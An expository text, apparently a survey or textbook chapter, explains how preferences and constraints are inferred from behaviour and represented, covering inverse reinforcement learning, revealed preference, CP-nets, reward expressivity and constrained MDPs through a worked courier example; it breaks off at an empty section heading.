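# Learning and representing the preferences and constraints of agents, alone and in interaction

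## What it means to infer preferences and constraints from behaviour

Inferring preferences and constraints from behaviour means working out, from a record of what an agent did, what the agent wants and what it will not or is not allowed to do. The agent can be a shopper, a driver, an animal or a robot. Economists took up the problem in the 1930s and control engineers in the 1960s. Computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL starts from the behaviour and infers the reward function.

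Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives as typical cases an economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a health researcher who wants to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit, and an engineer who records expert helicopter pilots. Arora and Doshi (2021) add the case of a driver merging onto a motorway from an entry ramp. An observer might learn the driver's preferences about safety and speed from recorded car paths. In all of these cases, the observer has a log of situations and actions but never sees the reward.

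*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes two difficulties that recur throughout the subject. First, several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so even unlimited data may only narrow the answer to a set, in which case the reward is called partially identifiable. Second, the observer has to assume some link between behaviour and reward, and this assumption is misspecified to some degree because real people depart from every simple link that anyone has proposed. Constraints make the first difficulty worse, because a person who obeys a ban on entering a place can avoid it as often as a person who strongly dislikes it.

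### A courier and the basic terms

A courier carries parcels from his home to a destination across town. One road leads through a market square, the other through a park. An observer follows 100 trips and counts 88 through the park and 12 through the market.

A *state* is a situation the agent can be in. The courier's four states are home, market, park and destination. An *action* is something he can do in a state. At home he picks one of the two roads, and once on a road he can only carry on. The *transition probability* p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. From the count, the observer estimates that the courier's policy at home gives the park road a probability of 0.88.

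The *reward function* r(s, a) attaches a number to each state and action, and the agent pursues a high total of these numbers over time. A *discount factor* β between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards: a reward one step away counts β times as much as the same reward now. The *value* V(s) is the discounted total that the agent can expect from state s onwards. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the total he can expect if he starts with action a and acts according to his preferences after that:

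Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with the sum taken over the next states s′.

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe it as the framework that economists and computer scientists share.

A *constraint* is a limit that the agent obeys regardless of reward. It can be hard, like a forbidden state or action, or soft, like a cap on an expected cost. A *demonstration* is one recorded sequence of states and actions, such as starting at home, taking the park road to the park, and continuing to the destination. The *behavioural model* is the assumption about how an agent's preferences lead to its behaviour.

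A *game* is a situation in which each agent's reward, called its *payoff*, depends on the actions of all the agents. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Two drivers who both keep to the right are in a Nash equilibrium because either would do worse by switching sides alone.

### From a frequency to a value

The most obvious behavioural model, perfect optimality, in which the agent takes the action with the highest Q in each state, cannot account for the courier's choices. Unless the two roads have exactly the same Q, a perfectly optimal courier takes the same one every day, so the model gives probability zero to the 12 trips on the other. Rawat and Rust call this problem statistical degeneracy. It arises in nearly all real data, because people in what looks like the same state do different things.

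Much of the field therefore assumes *softmax choice*, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ), with the sum taken over all actions b open in s.

The number σ, often called the temperature, sets how noisy the choice is. As σ falls towards zero the agent almost always takes the best action; as it grows he comes to choose evenly among all of them. Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another cancels the sum, and taking logarithms leaves

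ln [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] / σ.

The log-odds of choosing one action over another equal the difference between their values divided by the temperature. For the courier at temperature 1, the park's value is higher by ln(88/12), or about 2.

The courier's trips reveal only the difference between the action values, so values of 5 and 3 would produce the same trips as 0 and −2. The estimate of 2 for that difference also depends on the assumed temperature. At temperature 2, the same count implies a difference of 4. Even if the assumed temperature is right, a hundred trips leave sampling error, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.4 to 2.6. Q also combines immediate and later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the courier might lose 2 units on turning into the market road, or 2.2 units a step later while crossing the square, and his choices between the roads would be almost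 the same in both cases.

Economists and computer scientists derive softmax from different assumptions. In the economists' version, each road has a small bonus or penalty every morning (a sore foot, an errand on the way) that the courier knows and the observer does not, and he always takes the road that is better that day. If these shocks follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, his choices look to the observer exactly like softmax. The usual IRL version has no hidden shocks. Instead, the agent receives a bonus for varying his choices, equal to σ times the entropy of his policy, −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s). Either way, the value of a state becomes a softened maximum, V(s) = σ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ). If the park is worth 0, the market is worth −2 and σ = 1, leaving home is worth about 0.13, slightly more than the better road alone.

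Kang proves that, with matching scales, the hidden-shock and entropy explanations yield the same action values, policy and distribution of records, so observing behaviour cannot distinguish them. Rawat and Rust prefer hidden shocks because they find it unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. Some IRL methods instead treat the randomness as error. The interpretation matters to anyone who wants to help the courier, because his 12 market trips were good choices on those mornings if the shocks are real, but mistakes if the randomness is error.

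### Four explanations of the same record

Suppose that the observer settles on a gap of 2. What produces it is still open.

The courier may dislike the market's noise and crowds. On this reading, all other rewards are equal, and with a discount factor of 0.9, crossing the market has a reward of about −2.2. A standard IRL method returns this reading because it can explain his behaviour only through rewards.

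Another possibility is that a by-law bans carts from the market and the courier sometimes forgets it. Then the 12 market trips are lapses of attention, and the other 88 contain almost no information about his tastes, so he might love the market. Softmax choice handles this case badly, because a hard ban gives the market route a value of minus infinity and therefore predicts no market trips. The observer needs a separate model to explain the lapses. A soft constraint fits the data more easily. If the by-law allows each courier 12 crossings in 100 trips, a courier who enjoys the market and uses his whole allowance will produce exactly this record.

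It is also possible that he has no feelings about the market but believes that a jam blocks it. If the expected delay lowers his reward by 2 units, it produces the same gap as a dislike would. In that case, the gap comes from his beliefs about the transition probabilities, which may be false. Most methods assume that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities, an assumption economists call rational expectations. Occasionally the reward is clear enough that an observer can infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis, where the reward is almost certainly 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so the direction of serves reveals what the servers believe about their chances.

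Finally, he may expect another cart at the market. Suppose an empty market is worth 1 unit more to him than the park, a market with the other cart in it is worth 3 units less than the park, and the other cart is there three days in four. The park then comes out ahead by 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 1 = 2 on average. He prefers the market when it is empty, but avoids it because the other cart is usually there. An observer who leaves the other cart out of the model would wrongly infer that he prefers the park even to an empty market.

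### Origins

The economists' version began with Paul Samuelson in 1938. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, explain its principle that a consumer who buys one bundle of goods when another cost no more reveals a preference for the one she bought. Samuelson's weak axiom requires that she never reveal the opposite preference on another occasion. For example, a shopper who buys 4 loaves and 1 fish when a loaf costs 1 and a fish costs 2 spends 6, and could have bought 1 loaf and 2 fish for 5. If she later buys 1 loaf and 2 fish when a loaf costs 1 and a fish costs 3, so that both bundles cost 7, she violates the axiom, and no fixed preferences that favour more food over less can explain both purchases.

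Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition in 1950 to longer cycles of choices. In 1967 Sydney Afriat dealt with the data that researchers really have, a finite list of prices and purchases. His theorem ties the existence of a fitting utility function (the economist's counterpart of a reward function) to a condition that anyone can check: some such function fits the purchases if and only if one can find a number Uᵗ and a positive number λᵗ for every observation t such that

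Uˢ − Uᵗ ≤ λᵗ pᵗ · (xˢ − xᵗ) for every pair of observations s and t,

where pᵗ stands for the prices and xᵗ for the bundle bought. Uᵗ plays the part of the utility reached and λᵗ that of the worth of extra money. The theorem contains an early result about what behaviour cannot reveal. Whenever any utility function fits (leaving aside trivial ones under which the shopper is indifferent to everything), a continuous, increasing and concave one fits too, so purchases made under ordinary budgets can never refute those three properties. Note also that the shopper's constraint, her budget, is known from the start. In the courier's case the constraint may be the very thing in question.

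Engineers came to the problem by studying machines. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked for all the performance indices (formulas that score how well a system behaves) under which a given control law is optimal. He solved this for linear systems with constant coefficients, quadratic performance indices and a single control variable. A year later, Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in a NASA report called *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, asked what criterion a human pilot who performs optimally is optimizing. They pointed out that any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal under some criterion, so the question is meaningful only if the observer restricts which criteria are allowed. Their own calculations were inconclusive. They also described an early form of the specification problem, in which designers tried one performance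 index after another until they judged the machine's behaviour good, so that their judgement was the real criterion.

In 1973 Daniel McFadden derived the softmax formula for single choices from unobserved shocks to utility. John Rust extended it in 1987 to agents who look ahead, and economists call the result dynamic discrete choice. Computer scientists came to the problem later and largely independently. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and gives three algorithms for finding one. Ng and Russell wanted to use this work to teach machines skilled behaviour and to discover what a natural system, such as an animal, optimises.

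### Three purposes

How much of the ambiguity matters depends on what the answer is for.

Imitation is the least demanding use of inferred preferences. Somebody who wants a delivery robot to do the courier's round on the same streets can copy the 88–12 split without learning why it holds. An inferred reward function is at most a convenient tool here. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's, measured by the expert's own reward function, although the algorithm may never recover that function. Skalse and Abate likewise hold that inferred preferences need not capture the demonstrator's true intentions, so long as they help with imitation.

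Predicting the courier's choices under new conditions requires knowing why he avoided the market, because models that fit the old data equally well can give different forecasts. Suppose that the market opens to carts, the jam clears and the other cart stops coming, and that the courier knows all this. If he disliked the market, he still crosses it on 12 trips in 100. If he only feared the jam, the market and the park are now worth the same to him and he splits his trips evenly. If he was avoiding the other cart, the market is now worth 1 unit more than the park and he takes it about 73 times in 100. If a ban kept him out, the record supports no forecast.

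Economists take the risk because there is often no alternative. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data reveal little about what would happen at a lower rate. A team of economists estimated drivers' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax and used them to predict the effects of other taxes. They calculated that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions, but this remains a model's forecast. Field experiments provide better evidence that such models can predict behaviour. In some, a model fitted only to the control group has accurately predicted how the treated group would behave, though success in one setting does not show that the assumptions hold in another.

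Serving or regulating the agent is the most demanding purpose, because the observer acts on what it infers. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) considers a robot whose reward is the human's own reward function, which is initially unknown to the robot. Such a robot must distinguish preferences from beliefs. If a courier detours through parks because he wrongly expects a jam at the market, he would be glad to hear that the market is clear. A robot that inferred a love of parks would keep sending him the long way round. The same issue arises in route recommendation, where whether a traveller avoided a road out of taste or mistaken belief matters a good deal for advising her, though not for copying her route. Rawat and Rust report that a model of travellers' route preferences with 360 million parameters, built using Google Maps data on 110 million trips,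 produced recommendations that improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

A regulator also needs to separate preferences from constraints. If the courier dislikes the market but still crosses it on 12 trips in 100, a toll worth 1 unit to him reduces that to about 5. If he already means to obey a ban and the 12 trips are lapses, the toll may change nothing, and a clearer sign at the corner would prevent more of them.

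## Forms in which preferences and constraints are written down

An observer who concludes that the courier dislikes the market, or that a by-law keeps him out of it, still has to write that conclusion in a form that a person or program can use. These forms differ in what they can express and in how hard they are to fill in and consult.

### Orderings and utility functions

The simplest form is a preference ordering, a record of which options the agent finds at least as good as which others. Pigozzi, Tsoukiàs and Viappiani (2014), in *Preferences in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish being indifferent between two options from being unable to compare them. If the agent can compare every pair in a finite set and its preferences never form a cycle, an observer can assign higher numbers to better options. These numbers represent only the order, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 record the same preferences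 as 100, 2 and 0.

A utility function in the sense of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern carries more, because it also covers gambles. In the 1940s they showed that four conditions on an agent's preferences are enough to guarantee one:

- The agent can compare any two gambles.
- If he prefers A to B and B to C, he prefers A to C.
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
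- Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which of them he prefers.

An agent meets these conditions exactly when numbers can be assigned to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. The numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. For example, the courier values an empty market 1 unit more than the park, and a market with another cart in it 3 units less than the park. If the observer sets the shared market at 0 and the empty market at 1, the park is at 0.75, because the courier is indifferent between the park and a gamble with a 75% chance of an empty market and a 25% chance of a shared one.

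The third condition is hard to reconcile with constraints. For example, a courier violates it by refusing any chance of entering a forbidden square, however small the chance and however good the alternative outcome.

Decision-makers are also rarely able to state accurate numerical values, as Gouider (2017) notes in *Graphical Preference Representation under a Possibilistic Framework*. Even a plain ordering becomes unmanageable when the options are combinations. Cornelio, in *Preference reasoning and aggregation over combinatorial domains in uncertain and multi-agent scenarios*, gives the example of a meal with a first course, a main course, a dessert and a wine. Five choices for each give 625 possible meals.

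### Conditional preference networks

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, replaces the long list with a few statements about single features. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) defines it as a graph with one node per feature. An arrow from one feature to another means the preferred value of the second depends on the value of the first. Each node has a table giving the preference among its values for every combination of values of the features that point to it. Every statement holds "all else being equal", so it compares only options that differ in that one feature.

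One of their examples is a dinner with three features:

- Main course: meat is better than fish.
- Soup: with meat, fish soup is better than vegetable soup. With fish, vegetable soup is better, since the diner does not want two fish courses.
- Wine: with fish soup, white is better than red. With vegetable soup, red is better.

Changing one feature to a value that its table prefers is called an improving flip. In a net without cycles, one meal is better than another if and only if a chain of improving flips leads from the worse to the better. Writing out all the flips among the eight possible meals gives this order, from best to worst:

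1. Meat, fish soup, white wine
2. Meat, fish soup, red wine
3. Meat, vegetable soup, red wine
4. Meat, vegetable soup, white wine; and fish, vegetable soup, red wine
5. Fish, vegetable soup, white wine
6. Fish, fish soup, white wine
7. Fish, fish soup, red wine

The two meals in fourth place are incomparable because no sequence of improving flips leads from one to the other. The only improving flip from the fish meal changes the main course to meat, which gives the third meal, and from there the flips lead only to the second and the first. From the fourth-place meat meal, changing the wine gives the third meal and changing the soup gives the first. The fish meal breaks the preference about the main course, while the meat meal breaks the preferences about soup and wine. A CP-net ranks one breach at a parent feature as worse than one breach at its child, but it does not determine whether two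 breaches at lower features are worse than one at a higher feature.

To find the best meal, a program goes through the graph from the top and gives each feature its preferred value, which takes time proportional to the number of features. Sorting a set of meals into an order that the net allows is also quick. Deciding whether one outcome dominates another, meaning that every allowed order puts it ahead of the other, can be much harder. For features with two values each, Boutilier and colleagues show that the time grows with the square of the number of features if the graph is a directed tree. If the graph instead has at most one directed path between any two features, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* that dominance is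 PSPACE-complete for general CP-nets, which may contain cycles. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. When cycles are allowed, checking that the statements do not contradict each other is also PSPACE-complete.

### Reward functions and their limits

CP-nets describe a single choice with known results. For behaviour over time, the usual form is the reward function r(s, a), which is called Markov because the reward depends only on the current state s and action a. In an environment with 20 states and two actions in each, such a function needs only 40 numbers to rank more than a million deterministic policies.

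Markov reward functions, however, cannot express some rankings. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study three ways of stating a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. For each, they find tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

Their central counterexample fits the courier. Suppose that he makes one trip in the morning and one in the afternoon, and wants to take each road once a day, in either order. The states are "morning" and "afternoon". Let m₁ and p₁ be the rewards for market and park in the morning, and m₂ and p₂ those in the afternoon. With discount factor β, the four possible days earn

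- market, then park: m₁ + βp₂
- park, then market: p₁ + βm₂
- market twice: m₁ + βm₂
- park twice: p₁ + βp₂

The first two totals have the same sum as the last two, m₁ + p₁ + β(m₂ + p₂). No choice of the four numbers can therefore give both mixed days higher totals than both uniform days, because the first sum would then have to be larger than the second.

The difficulty arises because the state "afternoon" leaves out what the courier did in the morning. If the observer splits it into "afternoon after market" and "afternoon after park", a reward of 1 for switching roads solves the problem. Abel and colleagues keep the states fixed, partly because the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length. Another of their counterexamples is less troubling because, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains, it relies on two policies that differ only in a state that neither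 ever reaches.

Abel and colleagues also give polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable reward function or report that none exists. The algorithms turn the task into linear inequalities on the rewards and solve them. In experiments on small environments, the team drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets, and the share of inexpressible sets rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them, which limits transfer.

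In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) require a reward function to rank all policies correctly, because a learning program seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment and the ranking of imperfect policies therefore matters. If the task is only to follow one given deterministic policy, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal. But for most tasks of three kinds, they show that no Markov reward ranks all policies correctly.

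Multi-objective tasks involve several rewards, such as speed and safety. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward function can replace them only if the agent's objective amounts to a weighted sum of those rewards. Suppose the courier judges a policy by the lower of its two expected scores. A fast road scores 1 for speed and 0 for safety, and a safe road the reverse. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an expected score of ½ on both, so he prefers the coin toss to either road. A single reward that gives the two roads equal value must give the coin toss the same value too, so it cannot represent his preferences.

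The second kind is risk-sensitive. Someone may prefer a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists model such caution by applying a concave function, such as a logarithm, to the total reward. Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward produces such a transformed total over all conceivable trajectories. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, and a Markov reward does not depend on that. A suitable reward may exist for a particular environment, but designing it requires detailed knowledge of that environment, and it may fail in others.

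Modal tasks concern what the agent could do, such as the instruction to always be able to return to the start. An ordinary reward function can express this instruction in any one known environment by penalising the states from which the agent cannot return, but no single reward function expresses it in every environment. For example, if an observer fitted a reward function to the trips of a courier who follows this rule, the observer would learn a list of streets to avoid, which wouldn't help in another town.

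Specialised learning algorithms exist for many of these tasks, so the limits come from the Markov reward function rather than from reinforcement learning itself. But most methods that infer rewards fit a single Markov reward function, so they are misspecified for a person with such aims.

### Forms with memory

A temporal-logic formula is a statement about a whole trajectory, built from terms like "always", "eventually" and "until". "Always not in the market" expresses a ban. "Eventually in the market and eventually in the park" is true on the days when the courier takes each road once.

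A reward machine, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds a small memory to a reward function. It consists of a finite set of memory states, rules for moving between them when certain events occur, and rewards that depend on the current memory state. For the courier's two-trip day, the memory only has to record which road he took in the morning.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares ways of specifying objectives and finds that temporal logic, despite its greater memory, is not better than Markov rewards in every respect. In a loop of two states with two actions, reward machines and temporal logic can express an ordering of policies that Markov rewards cannot. But Markov rewards can also express an ordering that temporal logic cannot. In a deterministic environment, for example, a formula is either true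 or false of each deterministic policy, so it cannot rank three such policies as good, middling and bad.

A reward machine's memory adds computation, because a planning program must track it together with the environment. Four environment states and three memory conditions, for example, make up to twelve combinations. Formulas are easy for people to read, and researchers can learn them from demonstrations, but the number of candidates grows very fast with formula length.

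### Graded constraints, bans and caps

Constraints can also come in degrees. In constraint satisfaction, a "soft constraint" is a rule that grades each combination of values, not a cap on expected cost. *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* (Loreggia, Rossi and Venable, 2017) describes the general scheme, a structure called a semiring. This consists of a set of grades with a best and a worst element, one operation that determines which of two grades is better, and another that combines the grades from several constraints.

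Kinds of constraint differ in the grades they use and how they combine them. Hard constraints use the grades "true" and "false", combined by "and". Fuzzy constraints use grades from 0 to 1 and rate an option by its lowest grade. Weighted constraints use penalties and add them up. These rules can rank the same options differently. Suppose the park gets 0.9 for quiet and 0.4 for punctuality, and the market gets 0.5 and 0.6. The market is better under the fuzzy rule because its lowest grade is 0.5, against the park's 0.4. If each grade's shortfall from 1 counts as a penalty, the park is better, with a total of 0.7 against the market's 0.9.

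Semiring constraints, unlike CP-nets, can represent any partial order, and comparing two complete options only requires computing their grades. However, someone has to supply the grades for each constraint, and finding the best option is hard in general, though it is fast for some structures, such as tree-shaped fuzzy problems.

For decisions over time, the standard way to write a cost limit is the constrained Markov decision process. It has a reward function r, a cost function c and a cap d, and the agent looks for the policy that solves

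maximise E[Σ βᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ βᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

where E is the expectation and the sums run over time steps t. If each forbidden step costs 1 and d is 0, the agent must keep the probability of a violation at zero, as under a hard ban.

A large penalty in the reward function can have a different effect from a ban. The table compares three optimal couriers. The first is banned from crossing the market, the second loses 100 units each time he crosses it, and the third may cross it on an average of up to 12 trips in 100.

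| Situation | Ban | Penalty of 100 | Cap of 12 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The market is worth 2 more than the park | Never crosses | Never crosses | Crosses on 12 trips in 100 |
| The market is worth 150 more than the park | Never crosses | Always crosses | Crosses on 12 trips in 100 |
| A short cut gains 1 unit, with a 1-in-200 risk of a diversion through the market | Refuses the short cut | Takes it | Takes it |
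| The only open road leads through the market | Has no permitted trip | Crosses | Has no permitted trip |

In any one finite environment where the agent can obey the ban, a large enough penalty produces the same best policy as the ban, which is why penalties often work in practice. How large the penalty must be depends on the rewards and risks in that environment. With a penalty of K, a gain of 1 outweighs any risk below 1 in K of breaking the ban, so a penalty that works in one city may fail in another. An infinite penalty would make a 1% risk of breaking the ban and a certainty of breaking it both worth minus infinity, so the reward function could no longer rank them.

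A cap is just as hard to replace with a penalty. If crossing the market is worth 2 units more to the courier than going through the park, he always crosses it when the penalty per crossing is below 2 and never does when it is above 2. At exactly 2 he is indifferent between all splits, so 12 crossings in 100 is only one of infinitely many optimal policies. More generally, Skalse and Abate consider an agent who first brings one reward up to a threshold and then maximises another. They prove that no single Markov reward ranks policies as this agent does, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold.

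Several rewards together can express more than a single reward can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a set of Markov rewards that characterises it. For the courier who wants to take each road once a day, one reward can count market trips and another park trips, with a minimum of one for each. These minimums apply to averages, so a randomised policy can meet them without doing what the courier wants. If he tosses a coin before each trip, he takes each road once a day on average, but on half of all days he takes the same road twice.

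### Several agents

In a game, preferences are usually written as one payoff function per player, which assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. A reward that depends only on the courier's own action cannot record that he likes an empty market and avoids a shared one. Payoff tables grow quickly with the number of players, and ten couriers with two roads each already need 1,024 numbers per courier.

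Payoff functions do not specify which outcome is better for the group. Rossi, Venable and Walsh addressed this in 2004 with mCP-nets, in which each of m agents has a CP-net and a vote determines which outcome is better. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) analyses two of the proposed voting rules. Under the Pareto rule, one outcome is better for the group than another if every agent prefers it. Under the majority rule, the agents who prefer it must outnumber all those who prefer the other outcome or cannot compare the two.

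The Pareto rule leaves many pairs undecided, and the majority rule can produce cycles. Suppose three friends are choosing a bottle of wine to share. The first ranks red over white over rosé, the second white over rosé over red, and the third rosé over red over white. By two votes to one, red beats white, white beats rosé and rosé beats red. Under the Pareto rule, no wine beats any other. Merging everyone's graded constraints into one problem has a different drawback. Cornelio points out that one person's low grade for a dish can lower the grade of every menu that contains it, even if everyone else likes the dish.

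### Whether preferences are the right thing to record

All these forms record how an agent ranks options, or which ones it rules out, but not its reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to theories that treat preferences as basic in explaining what people value, how anyone can know it, or what an AI system ought to do. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that preferences mix values with other signals and carry no information about justification or social meaning. It adds that companies and governments have learned to exploit people while claiming to serve their preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises current methods of training language models on human preferences for treating those preferences as the same for everyone and fixed over time.

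A courier may take the route through the park because he enjoys the trees, or because he promised his daughter to stay away from heavy traffic. Both reasons can produce the same ordering of routes, the same rewards and the same trips, so these may not reveal which reason he has. The difference matters if his daughter releases him from the promise, because he then has reason to change his route only if the promise was why he took it.

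One reply is that a representation only has to suit its use. Abel and colleagues treat reward as a language for conveying a task to a learning agent, and leave open what the task is. On this view, a reward function is adequate if it makes a delivery robot behave correctly, whatever it omits. This is a good defence when the aim is imitation, but much weaker when the machine is supposed to serve the courier.

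Using the same forms in richer ways can capture part of what is missing. Loreggia and colleagues propose modelling duties as hard constraints. An action is permissible if it satisfies all the constraints, and obligatory if it is the only one that does. They also take up the economist Amartya Sen's idea of ranking preference orderings by how moral they are, so that a person can have one preference and rank it below another that he wishes he had. However, they concede that Kant's criteria for a permissible action are very different from a list of forbidden combinations, so somebody has to do the moral reasoning before anyone can write down a constraint.

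## Inferring a reward function from one agent's behaviour

Giving every state and action its own free number in the reward function r(s, a) would take more data than an observer usually has. The usual shortcut is to describe each pair by a few *features* φ and to fit one weight θ per feature:

r(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_K φ_K(s, a).

The courier example needs only one feature, "market", which is 1 when the courier turns into the market road and 0 otherwise. Its weight θ is his reward for that turn. The methods below differ mainly in how they pick the weights and how much computation this takes.

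### The margin rule

Ng and Russell's 2000 paper assumes that the observer knows the agent's policy and that the policy is optimal. A fixed policy determines how often the agent visits each state, so the value of every action is a linear function of the rewards. Optimality can then be written as a set of linear inequalities requiring the chosen action in each state to be worth at least as much as any other.

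A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of these inequalities, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore add up the gaps in value between the chosen action and the next best one in each state, then subtract a penalty of λ times the total size of the rewards. They use a linear program to find the rewards between −R and R that maximize the result.

Take a courier who always goes through the park, put the rewards on the two places and ignore discounting. The program maximises

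r(park) − r(market) − λ(|r(park)| + |r(market)|).

If λ is below 1, the program assigns a reward of R to the park and −R to the market. If λ is above 1, it assigns zero to both. The program gets the direction of his preference right, but the size of the preference comes entirely from the limits the observer chose.

In 2006 Ratliff and colleagues kept the margin but made it larger for policies that differ more from the demonstrated one. Rawat and Rust report the main objection to margin rules: they require the demonstration to clearly beat the alternatives, but real demonstrations are noisy and depend on things the features leave out. For example, the courier's 88–12 split earns a weighted average of what the two roads earn, so no weight on "market" can make it better than both "always park" and "always market".

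### Feature matching

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm of 2004 avoids the need for a winner. It uses the *feature counts* of a policy, meaning the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average:

μ(π) = E[Σ βᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)].

With a linear reward, the value of a policy π is θ · μ(π), where θ is the weight vector and μ(π) is the policy's feature counts. Two policies with equal feature counts have the same value under every θ. If θ has length at most 1, the values of two policies differ by at most the distance between their counts. Matching the expert's counts is therefore enough for imitation.

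The algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the largest margin, then finds the best policy for those weights. Suppose it starts with "always market", which has a count of 1 per trip against the courier's 0.12. A weight of −1 separates them best, and the best policy for that weight is "always park", with a count of 0. No weight now puts the courier ahead of both policies, so the search ends. The algorithm outputs a mixture that reproduces his count by following "always market" on 12% of trips and "always park" on the rest. The weights are used only to find this mixture and are not an estimate of his tastes.

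### Maximum entropy

In a larger town, many policies share the same feature counts. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the one with the highest entropy, because it adds the fewest assumptions beyond the counts. Finding it is a standard constrained optimisation problem, with one Lagrange multiplier for each feature. The solution is softmax choice, and the multipliers are the reward weights θ, so the method returns a reward function, unlike feature matching alone.

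The 2008 version maximised the entropy of whole paths, which includes randomness from the environment as well as from the agent's choices. Rawat and Rust note that this creates a bias towards risk. For example, suppose a road is worth 0 when clear and −4 when jammed, and each happens on half of all days. Its average worth is −2, but at temperature 1 the 2008 version scores it at ln(½e⁰ + ½e⁻⁴), or about −0.7, as if the driver had some control over whether the road was clear. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues replaced path entropy with *causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. The two versions agree when transitions are deterministic.

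In the causal version, the value of each state is the softened maximum that goes with softmax choice. With Q written out, it becomes the *soft Bellman equation*:

V(s) = σ ln Σ exp([r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]/σ),

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. Since hidden Gumbel shocks lead to the same equation, maximum-entropy IRL in its causal form and dynamic discrete choice are the same probabilistic model, and an estimator developed for one works for the other. The equation has exactly one solution. Kang gives the short proof: if two guesses at the values differ by at most some amount, then putting both through the right-hand side leaves them at most β times that amount apart. With β = 0.9, a computer that starts from any guess and repeats the calculation 44 times removes more than 99% of the error.

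To fit the weights, the observer maximises the log-likelihood, which is the sum of ln π_θ(a | s) over all the observed choices. At temperature 1 its gradient is

observed feature counts − feature counts expected under π_θ.

In each round, the algorithm first runs a backward pass, which solves the soft Bellman equation for the current weights θ to get the policy. A forward pass then computes how often that policy would collect each feature. Finally, the algorithm moves the weights in the direction of the gradient.

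In the courier example, θ starts at 0, so the model gives the two roads equal probability and predicts 0.50 market turns per trip. The observer counted 0.12, so the gradient per trip is 0.12 − 0.50 = −0.38. With a step size of 1, θ becomes −0.38, and the model now predicts e^−0.38/(1 + e^−0.38) ≈ 0.41 market turns. The log-likelihood per trip rises from −0.69 to −0.57. The next gradient is 0.12 − 0.41 = −0.29, which takes θ to about −0.67. The steps shrink as the predicted count approaches the observed count, and θ settles at −1.99, where the model predicts 12 market trips in 100.

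*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that maximising the likelihood and matching the counts are the same problem when data are unlimited. With a finite set of demonstrations, they are the same only if transitions are deterministic. With random transitions, the two objectives differ by a term for the demonstrator's luck, meaning how much better or worse the states he reached were than he could have expected. Matching the counts is still a convex problem, so hill climbing cannot get stuck at a local optimum, but maximising the likelihood is in general not convex.

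### A distribution over rewards

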